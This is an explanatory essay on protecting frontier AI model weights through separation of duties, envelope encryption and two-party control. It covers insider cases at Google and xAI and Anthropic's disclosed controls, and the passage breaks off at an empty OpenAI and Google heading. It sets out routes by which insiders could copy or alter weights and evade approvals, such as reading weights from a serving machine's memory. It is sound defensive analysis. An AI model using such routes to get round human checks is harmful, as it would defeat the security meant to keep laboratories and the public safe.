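# Separating model developers, infrastructure administrators and key custodians in AI model security

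## The three roles and what each can do to a model

When an AI laboratory trains a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, it produces a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. To protect them, a laboratory can have some employees train the model, others run the machines that store and serve it, and a separate group control the encryption keys. Security engineers call this separation of duties, which means dividing the permissions that a harmful act requires so that no one person can complete it.

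Weights get this attention because they take the least effort to steal relative to their value. An attacker who wants to rebuild a frontier model from scratch has to gather the data, work out the training methods and pay for the computing. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. An attacker who has the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure into which the weights fit) and computing power to run it. The attacker might infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

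Copying is also irreversible, because a laboratory cannot revoke a stolen file as it would a stolen password. The laboratory's filters, account bans and usage monitoring all run on its own servers, so they don't restrict a thief who runs the model elsewhere. Training builds some refusals into the weights, and these remain in the copy, but further training can remove them. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It bases that count on press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

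In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder sorted security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and unauthorised denial of its use. For model weights, that means copying them, altering them and making them unusable. RAND's report covers only theft, but a scheme for dividing control has to address all three harms, because a measure that makes copying harder can easily make it easier for someone to lock everybody out. Saltzer and Schroeder also noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system, a complication that underlies everything below.

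### Envelope encryption

The simplest way to protect a stored file is to encrypt it with one key and guard the key. Large systems usually add a second key that encrypts the first, a method called envelope encryption. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* describes the procedure for data in general. The procedure for model weights is as follows.

1. A machine generates a data key and encrypts the weights with it.
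2. The machine sends the data key, but not the weights, to a key management service, which is software that decides who may use a key and records each use.
3. The service encrypts the data key with a wrapping key and returns the result, the "wrapped" data key. The wrapping key stays inside the service, usually in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them.
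4. The machine stores the encrypted weights with the wrapped data key beside them, and discards the plain data key.

To load the model, a machine fetches the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key, then sends the wrapped key to the service to be unwrapped. The service checks whether the requester has permission. If so, it returns the plain data key, and the machine decrypts the weights itself.

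The extra layer is needed because Google Cloud's service accepts at most 64 kibibytes of data in one encryption request. Frontier weights run to terabytes, but a data key fits easily within that limit. Google Cloud also points out that a central service gives an organisation a single place to restrict and audit access, which matters more for the division of control. A storage administrator who holds both the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key still cannot read the weights unless the service unwraps the key. Protecting the weights at rest therefore depends on who is allowed to request that.

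### The roles and their powers

A model developer trains, fine-tunes or studies a model and writes the code to do it. An infrastructure administrator has privileged control of the machines, storage and networks that a model trains or runs on. A key custodian is responsible for an encryption key, a share of one, or a credential that activates it.

A key custodian need not ever decrypt anything. The key management service from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, separates managing a key from using it. According to AWS's *Default key policy*, "key administrators" can enable a key, disable it and change its policy, but have no permission to encrypt or decrypt with it, which "key users" can do. At a laboratory, the key users would mostly be programs that load the weights for training and serving.

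What each role could do to a model depends on the setup, so the table below assumes a specific one. The laboratory stores weights only in encrypted form. The key service unwraps data keys only for approved jobs. Only custodians can change the list of approved jobs, and they have no accounts on the storage or serving machines. Developers submit jobs but have no administrator rights. The machines use unencrypted memory. The entries are inferences from these assumptions and from how envelope encryption works, and a real laboratory's settings could change several of them.

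| Who acts | Copy the weights | Alter them | Make them unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Possible, if an approved job runs the developer's code and can send files out | Yes: altering weights is the job, and a harmful change can pass for ordinary training | Can spoil a version still in training, but not stored copies without deletion rights |
| Administrator | Stored files: only in encrypted form. Running model: yes, from memory | Yes, in memory, or by changing the software that serves the model | Yes: delete the files and backups, or stop the machines |
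| Custodian | No: has the key but not the file | No | Yes: disable or delete the wrapping key |
| Developer and administrator | Yes, with a plausible job as cover | Yes, and can put the altered model into service | Yes, by deletion |
| Developer and custodian | Yes, if the developer can fetch the encrypted file: the custodian approves unwrapping somewhere else | As the developer alone, plus approval for a job that should not have had it | Yes, through the key |
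| Administrator and custodian | Yes, including stored models that no machine is running | Yes: decrypt, change and re-encrypt, so that the file looks genuine | Yes, beyond recovery: files, backups and key |

Any two of the three roles can copy the weights together under the right conditions. Separation of duties therefore protects against one dishonest person, or an outsider who has taken over one person's account, but does much less against two people working together. The custodian is the only one who cannot copy anything alone. Whether a developer can copy the weights alone depends on whether approved jobs can send large files out of the cluster, so limiting outgoing traffic may protect against developers more than any rule about keys. RAND notes that the size of frontier weights makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It adds that most uses of a model don't require flexible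 read access to the full weights, so a laboratory can give many developers an interface to the model instead of the file.

The last column looks worse, because the administrator and the custodian can each deprive the laboratory of its model without the other's help. Appointing a custodian created the second of these dangers. Cloud providers reduce it by delaying key deletion. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default. During that time nobody can use the key, but an authorised person can cancel the deletion. Afterwards, data encrypted under the key is usually unrecoverable. AWS also logs the request and the deletion. Key administrators can schedule a deletion by default, but an organisation can withhold that power by clearing one option when it creates the key.

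Two other AWS defaults undermine the table's assumptions. AWS warns that key administrators can change a key's policy to give themselves permissions they did not have, including permission to decrypt. A custodian who does this still lacks the encrypted file, so the damage is limited. The second default is more serious. The standard policy gives the cloud account that owns a key full access to it, and lets the account's own access rules grant that access to others. If a laboratory keeps its weights and keys in one account and leaves this setting alone, an infrastructure administrator who controls the account's access rules can gain access to the wrapping key. That administrator then has the powers the table lists for administrator and custodian together, even if the organisation chart separates the two roles.

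Removing the default can leave a key that nobody can manage, which is presumably why the default exists. In AWS's example, a key's policy names only one user. If someone deletes that user, the organisation has to ask AWS Support to restore access to the key.

### What key custody cannot reach

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit. Training or serving a model requires arithmetic on the weights, and ordinary hardware does that arithmetic on unencrypted numbers. So the machine unwraps the data key, decrypts the weights and holds them in memory for as long as the model runs, which may be weeks at a time for a popular model.

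An administrator of that machine may be able to read them there. Someone with full control of an operating system can generally inspect the memory of a running program, take a snapshot of a virtual machine, or replace the serving software with a version that writes a copy to disk. None of these methods requires the wrapping key, so the key service's log would contain only one ordinary request from an approved job.

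This follows from the design and does not depend on one provider's product. Google's *I want to use client-side encryption with a cloud KMS*, a guide to its Tink encryption library, describes the same sequence, in which the service decrypts the data key and the library then uses it to decrypt the data locally. The wrapping key never leaves the service, but the decrypted data key and the data it unlocks are both available outside it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 glossary reflects this limit by defining encipherment as scrambling that makes data safe "for transmission or storage", without mentioning use. Processors that encrypt their own memory, and that can attest to the software they are running, reduce this exposure.

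The same fact limits the custodian's power to stop a model. Disabling the wrapping key prevents new copies from starting but does not halt machines that have already loaded the weights, so it is a poor way to stop running copies in an emergency. AWS explains that in its own service, resources encrypted under a data key keep working until something needs the wrapping key again, for example at a restart.

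Key custody still protects backups, discarded disks and older models that nobody is serving. It also protects models from the many employees who can read a storage system but can't administer a serving machine. However, it doesn't remove the laboratory's need to trust the serving machine's administrator.

### Four controls that are easy to confuse

Separation of duties is often mentioned with least privilege, dual control and split knowledge, but they are different things. A good arrangement uses all four, though an organisation can have any one without the others.

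*Separation of duties* divides functions between people. For example, one administrator grants access to the weights and a colleague in another department keeps the log of who received it, so an administrator who gives a friend access cannot also erase the record. This arrangement does not include dual control, because each person acts alone without a second approval, and nobody holds part of a secret. If the administrator can also read the payroll system, which has nothing to do with the job, the arrangement also lacks least privilege.

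*Least privilege* means giving each person only the access their job needs, but a single job can require too much access. At a small laboratory, one engineer might train the model, run the servers and manage the keys. Even with only the permissions those tasks require, that engineer can steal the weights.

*Dual control* requires two authorised people for an action; "two-party control" and "two-person rule" are names for forms of it. Two developers who must approve each other's requests to download weights are under dual control, but there is no separation between their functions. Both do the same work, probably for the same manager and against the same deadline, and each will soon need the other's approval again. If both can also download models they never work on, least privilege is missing too. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of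 controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls dual control "dual authorization" and suggests rotating the duty among people to reduce the risk of collusion. It also says organisations should consider the risk of requiring two people where public safety may depend on an immediate response.

*Split knowledge* divides a secret so that no one holder learns all of it. For example, two administrators from the same team might each type half of a key into an HSM when they install it, so that neither knows the full key. But if the HSM then accepts commands from either of them alone, one person can decrypt the weights at any time, so split knowledge of the key has not produced dual control over its use. The two administrators also have the same function, and they may well have far more access than their work needs.

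Accountants recognise a looser form of separation, in which the same clerk may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for others, so long as nobody issues a cheque for a voucher they prepared. The two developers meet that standard, because neither approves their own requests. The stricter form permanently assigns the two steps to different jobs. It takes more effort, because the approver has to understand work they don't do. For an action as hard to undo as copying the weights, the stricter form looks like the better default, mainly because two people who trade approvals every week have an ongoing reason to be lenient with each other.

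### Where the ideas come from

The two-key idea in computing goes back at least to the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protecting information, two of which are still in daily use. The first is least privilege, which they applied to programs as well as people, mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors. The second is separation of privilege, the principle that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. They credited this observation to Roger Needham, who made it in 1973. Once the mechanism is locked, different people, programs or organisations can hold the two keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information.

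Their two examples illustrate different controls, though they did not point this out. A safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's, and the two parties have different roles and interests, so it is closer to what is now called separation of duties. A nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the same command requires two people doing the same job, which is now called dual control.

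David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of separation of duties into computer security in 1987. Military security policy had concentrated on keeping secrets from leaking. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses care at least as much about integrity, meaning that nobody can falsify the records, and that separating duties is one of the main ways they achieve it. Professional societies and US government bodies convened a meeting about their paper that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The concern that someone could alter a model's weights while the laboratory goes on trusting the model grew out of this work on integrity.

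The current official wording is control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that require separation, and to "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". A laboratory that leaves the default key policy unchanged would fail the second requirement, because its permissions don't keep the two roles apart even if it has documented them. NIST's discussion of the control describes the aim as reducing the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", which matches the table above, where the protection is strongest against people acting alone.

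The same discussion includes an example that applies directly to weights, which is that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audit functions. Violations can also span several systems, so an organisation has to examine all of them together. A developer's permissions in the training cluster and in the key service may each look harmless until someone compares them. AC-5 does not specify which duties to separate and leaves a blank for each organisation to fill in.

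## Two insider incidents: copied files at Google and a changed prompt at xAI

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential documents describing the company's AI supercomputers. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, someone changed the Grok chatbot's instructions without review. Neither person copied or altered model weights, so neither case is a direct test of key custody. But both people misused access they already had, and dividing permissions would have helped much more in one case than the other.

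### What Ding could read, and how he copied it

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his duties included writing software that made graphics processors (GPUs) run efficiently for machine learning. For this work, Google authorised him to read confidential information about the data centres' hardware, the software that managed it, and the AI models it supported.

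The files he took concerned Google's AI hardware and related software, not model weights. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concern Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and the software that manages them. Two concern its GPU systems, and two concern a custom network card and its software. A competitor with these documents could learn a good deal about building a cluster like Google's, but would still have to train a model on it.

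Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain transfers out of the network, and Google also logged employees' uploads to services such as Google Drive. Prosecutors alleged that using Apple Notes helped Ding evade immediate detection, but they did not explain why. A likely reason is that such systems often identify a protected file by its label or format, which the text loses when it is pasted into a new document.

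The prosecutors' count of the files grew during the case. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) alleged more than 500, and a year later prosecutors alleged more than 1,000. By a post-trial hearing, the figure was 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

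### Nineteen months in the logs

Ding made the first upload on 21 May 2022 and the last of that series on 2 May 2023. Google discovered the uploads on or about 29 December 2023, more than 19 months after the first and nearly eight months after the last.

Google had a chance to find the earlier uploads three weeks sooner. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed. On 8 December, he told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had destroyed every copy of Google's non-public information in his possession, but did not mention the earlier files. He resigned on 26 December. About three days later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up, Zhisuan. Google then suspended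 his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads.

The delay probably mattered, because Ding made a second copy of the stolen trade secrets after the affidavit. He downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's verdict announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. If Google had searched his full history on 8 December, it would have known about the cloud account before then.

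Google also monitored employees by comparing badge records with the network locations of their logins. Surveillance footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his office entrance on three days in December when Ding was in China. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for this to make it look as though he was at work. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, identifies the employee as an intern.

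### Where the case stands

A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage also requires that the defendant knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused a new trial. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

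On 20 August, Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions for insufficient evidence that Ding had intended or known his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The seven theft convictions stand, but accounts from early 2026 that call Ding a convicted spy are out of date.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such serious conduct, NDTV Profit reported. Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, according to ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026), and Ding is contesting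 his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A sentence this short is a reason not to rely much on the courts to deter theft. A thief who expects to sell a frontier model's weights for a large sum may well risk a year in prison.

### Would dividing permissions have stopped Ding?

Ding used his permission to read the documents and his ability to send files out of the network. Other people already held the power to examine the logs.

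Separation of duties does little against engineers who copy designs they must read to do their work, so moving the permission to read to another role would have achieved little in Ding's case. Google could perhaps have limited what he saw by applying least privilege more strictly. Prosecutors alleged that it already restricted the trade secrets to employees whose duties related to them. A stricter rule might have withheld some of the TPU material, since the duties prosecutors described centred on GPUs. But Ding worked on this platform, so he would probably have kept access to much of what he took.

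Controlling outgoing files is more promising. I doubt that writing GPU software requires uploads to a personal cloud account, and the indictment gives no reason to think it does.

Google could have blocked such uploads or required a colleague in another department to approve them. Either control would have stopped the method Ding used. He could still have photographed his screen, but photographing 14,000 pages is slow and more likely to be seen, so the theft would probably have been slower and smaller.

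Separation of duties protected the logs as designed. Ding could not erase the record of his uploads, so it was still there when investigators looked. But nobody examined the record for 19 months, so it did nothing to stop him. A rule that one unexplained upload triggers a search of the employee's whole history would have taken little effort and would have caught him on 8 December.

Weights are easier to protect from Ding's method than documents are, because nobody can paste terabytes of numbers into a notes application. Most developers also never need the weights file itself, so a laboratory can give the permission to export it to someone other than the developers without stopping ordinary work. The method is a greater danger to related knowledge that staff have to read, such as architecture notes and training methods.

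### The changed prompt at xAI

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation to tell a model how to behave. On 14 May 2025 Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X, Musk's social network, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said on X the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The company acknowledged that the change had circumvented its code review for prompts, but did not name the person or explain how they had done it.

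The prompt change at xAI was an unauthorised modification, the second of Saltzer and Schroeder's three harms. A few sentences of text changed what the model told the public, without access to the weights or to any key.

xAI promised three things. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

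xAI already had reason to enforce review of prompt changes. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation.

The May change required the power to put a new prompt into service. xAI had a review process, but at least one person could evidently change the live prompt without completing it. If the deployment system had required a second person's approval for any new prompt, and the person making the change had been unable to override it, they would have had to persuade or deceive a colleague. Separation would therefore probably have stopped this change, whereas it would only have slowed Ding.

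Only the promised checks do that. The monitoring team can shorten an incident once it has begun. Publication gives outsiders a record, but the record is reliable only if xAI's systems load the live prompt from the published copy. Otherwise, someone who can bypass review can also change the live prompt without publishing the change.

A worse incident followed in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had been live for about 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The incident counts against the monitoring promise, because 16 hours is a long time for a public bot with a team watching it. It isn't evidence that anyone broke the May promise about review, because xAI did not describe the update as unauthorised. It also shows a limit of approval, since a second person can stop an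 honest mistake only if they recognise it.

### The case against separation

The most common objection is delay. Researchers at a frontier laboratory run many experiments a day, and an approval that usually takes an hour can take an afternoon if the approver is in a meeting. Delay is more harmful in an emergency. If an xAI engineer had seen the bot's replies at 4 a.m. and wanted to correct the prompt, a strict two-person rule would have required waking a colleague while the replies continued.

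Approval fatigue is the more serious problem because it can make the control worthless while it still appears to work. Suppose 200 developers each need approval five times a day. The approvers then see 1,000 requests a day, or about 250,000 in a working year, of which perhaps one is a theft. They will not still be reading carefully by the 200,000th request, so the laboratory accepts the full delay and gets little more than a log entry with two names on it.

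Collusion can still defeat separation, which only raises the number of people a thief must recruit from none to one. The second person may not know what they are helping with. Whoever scanned Ding's badge may have thought they were doing a colleague a favour, and an approver who clicks "yes" for a friend in a hurry does much the same. This is less likely, but still possible, when approvers report to a different manager and don't need favours in return.

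These are good arguments against requiring approval for everything, but they are much weaker against requiring it for a few actions that are rare, hard to undo and seldom urgent. For weights, obvious candidates are exporting a full copy from the cluster, changing the list of jobs that may decrypt it, changing who controls the wrapping key, and deleting keys or backups. A laboratory might do these things only a few times a month, so an approver would have time to ask what each request is for, and a day's wait would do little harm.

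Prompt changes don't fit that description, because they are frequent and easy to reverse. A lighter rule suits them: any qualified colleague can approve a new prompt, the deployment system enforces the approval, and one person can restore the last approved version alone. This lets the engineer at 4 a.m. stop the damage without letting anyone deploy an unapproved prompt.

If only a short list of actions needs two people's approval, a thief will look for a route that isn't on it. Requiring two people for an export achieves little if an administrator can copy the same weights from a serving machine's memory. Theft in small pieces is also hard to cover, since none of Ding's 1,255 documents would have looked important enough to need a second signature. Against that kind of theft, a laboratory has to rely on narrower read access, limits on outgoing files, and someone who reads the logs.

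## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose about access to weights

Exporting a frontier model's weights is rare and irreversible, so it is one of the few actions for which requiring a second person's approval is clearly worth the delay. Anthropic publicly discussed such a requirement in July 2023 and described its own version in May 2025. OpenAI described one in 2024. Google has described comparable rules for its software and administrative actions in general.

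### Anthropic's two-party control

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It could no longer rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model needed the protections. They included filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and security to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief could run the model without the filters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes both, and presents two-party control over the weights as one of more than 100 new security controls.

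An employee who needs the weights first logs in with a physical security key, a small device the employee must have in hand. The employee also gives a justification, and a second party must authorise the request when it is made. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

Each of these steps blocks a different kind of theft. Someone who has stolen an employee's password doesn't have the device, and someone who has taken over the employee's laptop still needs a colleague to approve the request. The colleague can use the justification to judge the request, and an investigator can later compare it with what the employee did. Because approval comes at the time of the request, a manager can't approve a whole team's access months in advance. Expiry removes unneeded permissions that nobody remembers to withdraw. Linwei Ding, by contrast, had standing permission to read the designs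 he took from Google.

Anthropic also says that when only a few employees have access on a given day, security staff have fewer accounts to monitor in the logs, and an unusual one stands out.

An approved employee can still misuse the access. To counter this, Anthropic relies on limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. It gives no figure for the limit, and in 2025 it called these controls preliminary. The method suits weights because they are large. Two terabytes can leave over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour, but the same transfer takes more than two days at 10 megabytes per second and 23 days at one megabyte per second. Security staff could plausibly notice and stop a transfer that runs for three weeks.

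### What Anthropic leaves open

Anthropic does not state whether the second party must come from a different function than the requester. Its May 2025 report describes the approval as "peer review", and its February 2026 Risk Report asks only for "a second employee". The rule therefore requires dual control but may not require separation of duties. Under the published wording, two researchers on one team could approve each other's requests. Sending each request to someone outside the requester's reporting line would prevent this, and Anthropic may already do so.

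It also does not disclose who controls the encryption keys. The 2025 report mentions encryption only in a list of network measures. This matters because two-party control protects only the approved access route, and an administrator who can also change the permissions on the wrapping key could decrypt the files without anyone else's approval.

The rule also applies to employees, but most reads of the weights are by programs. Every serving machine has to load the model when it starts, and it would be impractical for a colleague to approve each load.

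Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from the end of August, reports that the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access, which doesn't require a request each time, to systems that contain weights or customer data that year. It doesn't give the number before or after. This doesn't contradict the two-party rule, because an administrator may well have a standing account on a serving machine without permission to export the model. But they may be able to read the weights in memory from such an account, as the first section explained.

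Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce. Outsiders can't tell how many remain. For public safety, Anthropic redacted a note in its February 2026 description of two-party control. Six months later, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company redacted its caveats on six of ten listed controls without identifying the six. Withholding such details is reasonable because they would be useful to a thief, but it keeps readers from judging how often the controls apply.

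By February 2026 the rule also covered other sensitive resources, which Anthropic doesn't name. But someone can misuse a model without access to its weights. In April 2026 contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors obtained a credential that let them use several models, including the then-restricted Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They never had the weights, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic was able to end the access within 90 minutes of learning about it because the model was still on its own servers.

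### Who may change the code around the weights

Someone who can't get a request approved might change the software that approves requests or the software that loads the model. Anthropic's rules on code changes address this by requiring extra reviews for some changes to repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure, and by giving designated teams ownership of critical parts of the code. Every change must also be cryptographically signed, which ties it to a particular person's key.

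Team ownership comes closest to separation of duties among Anthropic's published controls, assuming that an owner's approval is compulsory. A researcher who wanted the serving software to write a copy of the weights to disk would then need approval from the people who maintain that software, who have no stake in the researcher's deadline. The signature makes it harder for the author of a change to deny it later, but doesn't prevent anything by itself.

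To keep this from slowing engineers down, Anthropic uses Claude to "augment" the review of routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. One use is to re-check small updates to changes that a reviewer has already approved. This is sensible for productivity, but a careful insider could exploit it by getting a colleague to approve a harmless change and then adding a few malicious lines. Anthropic does not make clear whether Claude's judgement can replace a second review by the colleague or only inform it.

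### "Sophisticated" insiders

ASL-3 is a security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, which took effect on 14 May 2025. A model needs ASL-3 security once Anthropic cannot rule out that it has crossed certain capability thresholds. The standard is meant to provide a high level of protection against most attempts to steal weights, including those by criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. It does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company or about ten non-state groups with comparable resources.

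In a footnote, Anthropic divides the employees by their access to systems that process model weights. A "basic" insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access. A "sophisticated" insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access. Anthropic treats only basic insiders as in scope.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. A new engineer who may request access for an afternoon counts as a sophisticated insider, while an espionage expert in the sales department who can't request it counts as a basic one.

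A developer who can ask for time on those systems is out of scope, and so is an infrastructure administrator with an account on the serving machines. A key custodian with no account on those machines would count as basic. That person could lock the laboratory out of its own model, but this harm is out of scope because the scope covers only theft.

Anthropic therefore claims no particular level of protection against anyone who can make a request under two-party control. The rule still applies to these people and would hinder them, but Anthropic presents it mainly as a defence against an outsider who takes over one employee's account. That is the claim it can best support, because an honest approver has a fair chance of catching an outsider who doesn't know what the employee is working on, while a dishonest employee can write a good justification.

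When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it promised further work on more sophisticated insider threats. Its February 2026 Risk Report still listed them as out of scope, because defending against them requires investment beyond what Anthropic had achieved. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic said in August that no frontier developer, including itself, met that standard.

### Weights on other companies' machines

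Anthropic sells its main models directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. When a copy of a model is on a partner's machines, the infrastructure administrator works for that partner. Google also builds a competing model.

Anthropic requires partners to match its own controls. It lists multi-factor login, code review by more than one person, role-based access, checks that files are unaltered, logical separation, protections against insiders, audit logs, penetration tests and approval before anyone deploys a model. It does not explain how it verifies these controls, or whether the person who approves a deployment works for Anthropic or the partner.

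Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued in November 2025 that this arrangement violated Anthropic's own policy. The policy committed Anthropic to strong protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. He argued that such a team, with an executive's backing, could get physical access to machines holding Claude's weights, alter the access logs, and read the weights out of memory. He thought an attempt was unlikely, with around a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider one worth the risk within a year, but he objected that Anthropic had promised more than it could deliver.

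Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment, including clouds, and had made no exceptions, but he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, replied that the scenario was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, who could include people at a partner. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took "insider" to mean someone who works at Anthropic. He estimated that counting people at partners as insiders could raise the number of people excluded from 50 to 100 to two or three thousand.

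Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with *authorised* access to the weights, and that he didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems. As he understood it, partner staff who could reach the machines but had no authorisation were in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was well protected against them, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

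Habryka seems right about the wording. If partner staff are insiders, the definition excludes anyone with an account on the relevant machines, and if they aren't, the promise about espionage teams covers them in full. Neither reading matches what Karnofsky said he had in mind. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the weights were safe. Amazon, for example, designs its Nitro servers so that its own staff cannot log in and read a customer's data. This protects well against a dishonest employee who tries to log in, but less well against a team that can take the server apart, a problem that confidential computing tries to address.

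Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, issued under that version, again defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, but doesn't specify whether staff at a hosting company count.

Hosting weights with a partner could also strengthen separation if the laboratory kept the wrapping key. The partner's staff would have the encrypted file and the machines, while the laboratory's staff, with a different employer and different interests, would have the key. This would protect stored copies very well, but not a copy already in memory. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it uses this arrangement.

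On 19 October 2026 Anthropic added goals for physical and platform security to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets, because it is building more of its own data centres. The administrators of those data centres will presumably work for Anthropic or its contractors, so the partners' share of the problem may shrink. These administrators would clearly count as insiders, which would increase the number of insiders Anthropic has to guard against.

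### What changed in 2026

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, changed the status of all these controls. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required mitigations in place in time. Anthropic now finds its earlier lists of required controls too rigid, but keeps "ASL-3" as a useful description of a stronger tier of protection. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Habryka, who thought the old policy was "obviously unworkable" but also agreed with the objections to breaking it.

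Anthropic commits to keeping its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026, but reserves the right to change the methods. Two-party control is therefore a current practice rather than a fixed promise. Anthropic could replace it with something it considers equally strong, and might not have to explain publicly how the two compare.

The controls themselves have become stricter. The February report describes several that the 2025 report had mentioned only briefly or not at all:

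- Employees with privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, so a stolen session soon becomes useless. This limits the login, and the approval to use weights has its own expiry, whose length Anthropic doesn't give.
- Systems that hold weights accept only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved.
- Cloud rules prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter.
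- Sensitive operations fail if the request comes from an unapproved network location, even with valid credentials.

The last two measures could do more than the approval rule to stop a dishonest developer, who may get permission with a convincing justification but would still have nowhere to put the file.

In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic says it did this because its new Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced thieves, it was building new infrastructure quickly, and employees were using autonomous agents on a scale that its access controls weren't built for. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also cut standing access and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This is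 a considerable advance on the preliminary limits it put on the speed of outgoing traffic in 2025, because engineers now have to justify each exception before any data can leave.

Anthropic has begun to address alteration of the weights as well as theft. By October 2026 it had built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. If it works at scale, it should expose an administrator who deploys an altered model. It would not catch a developer who tampers with the model during training, because the altered weights would be the official ones.

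An incident at Anthropic that didn't involve weights shows why the people who run a control shouldn't also run its log. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's vendors for human feedback used its models without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. About 50,000 people had access, and their use came to some 133 million exchanges. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse. The same mistake would be possible with weights if one setting controlled both the approvals for access and the record of those approvals.

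### OpenAI and Google

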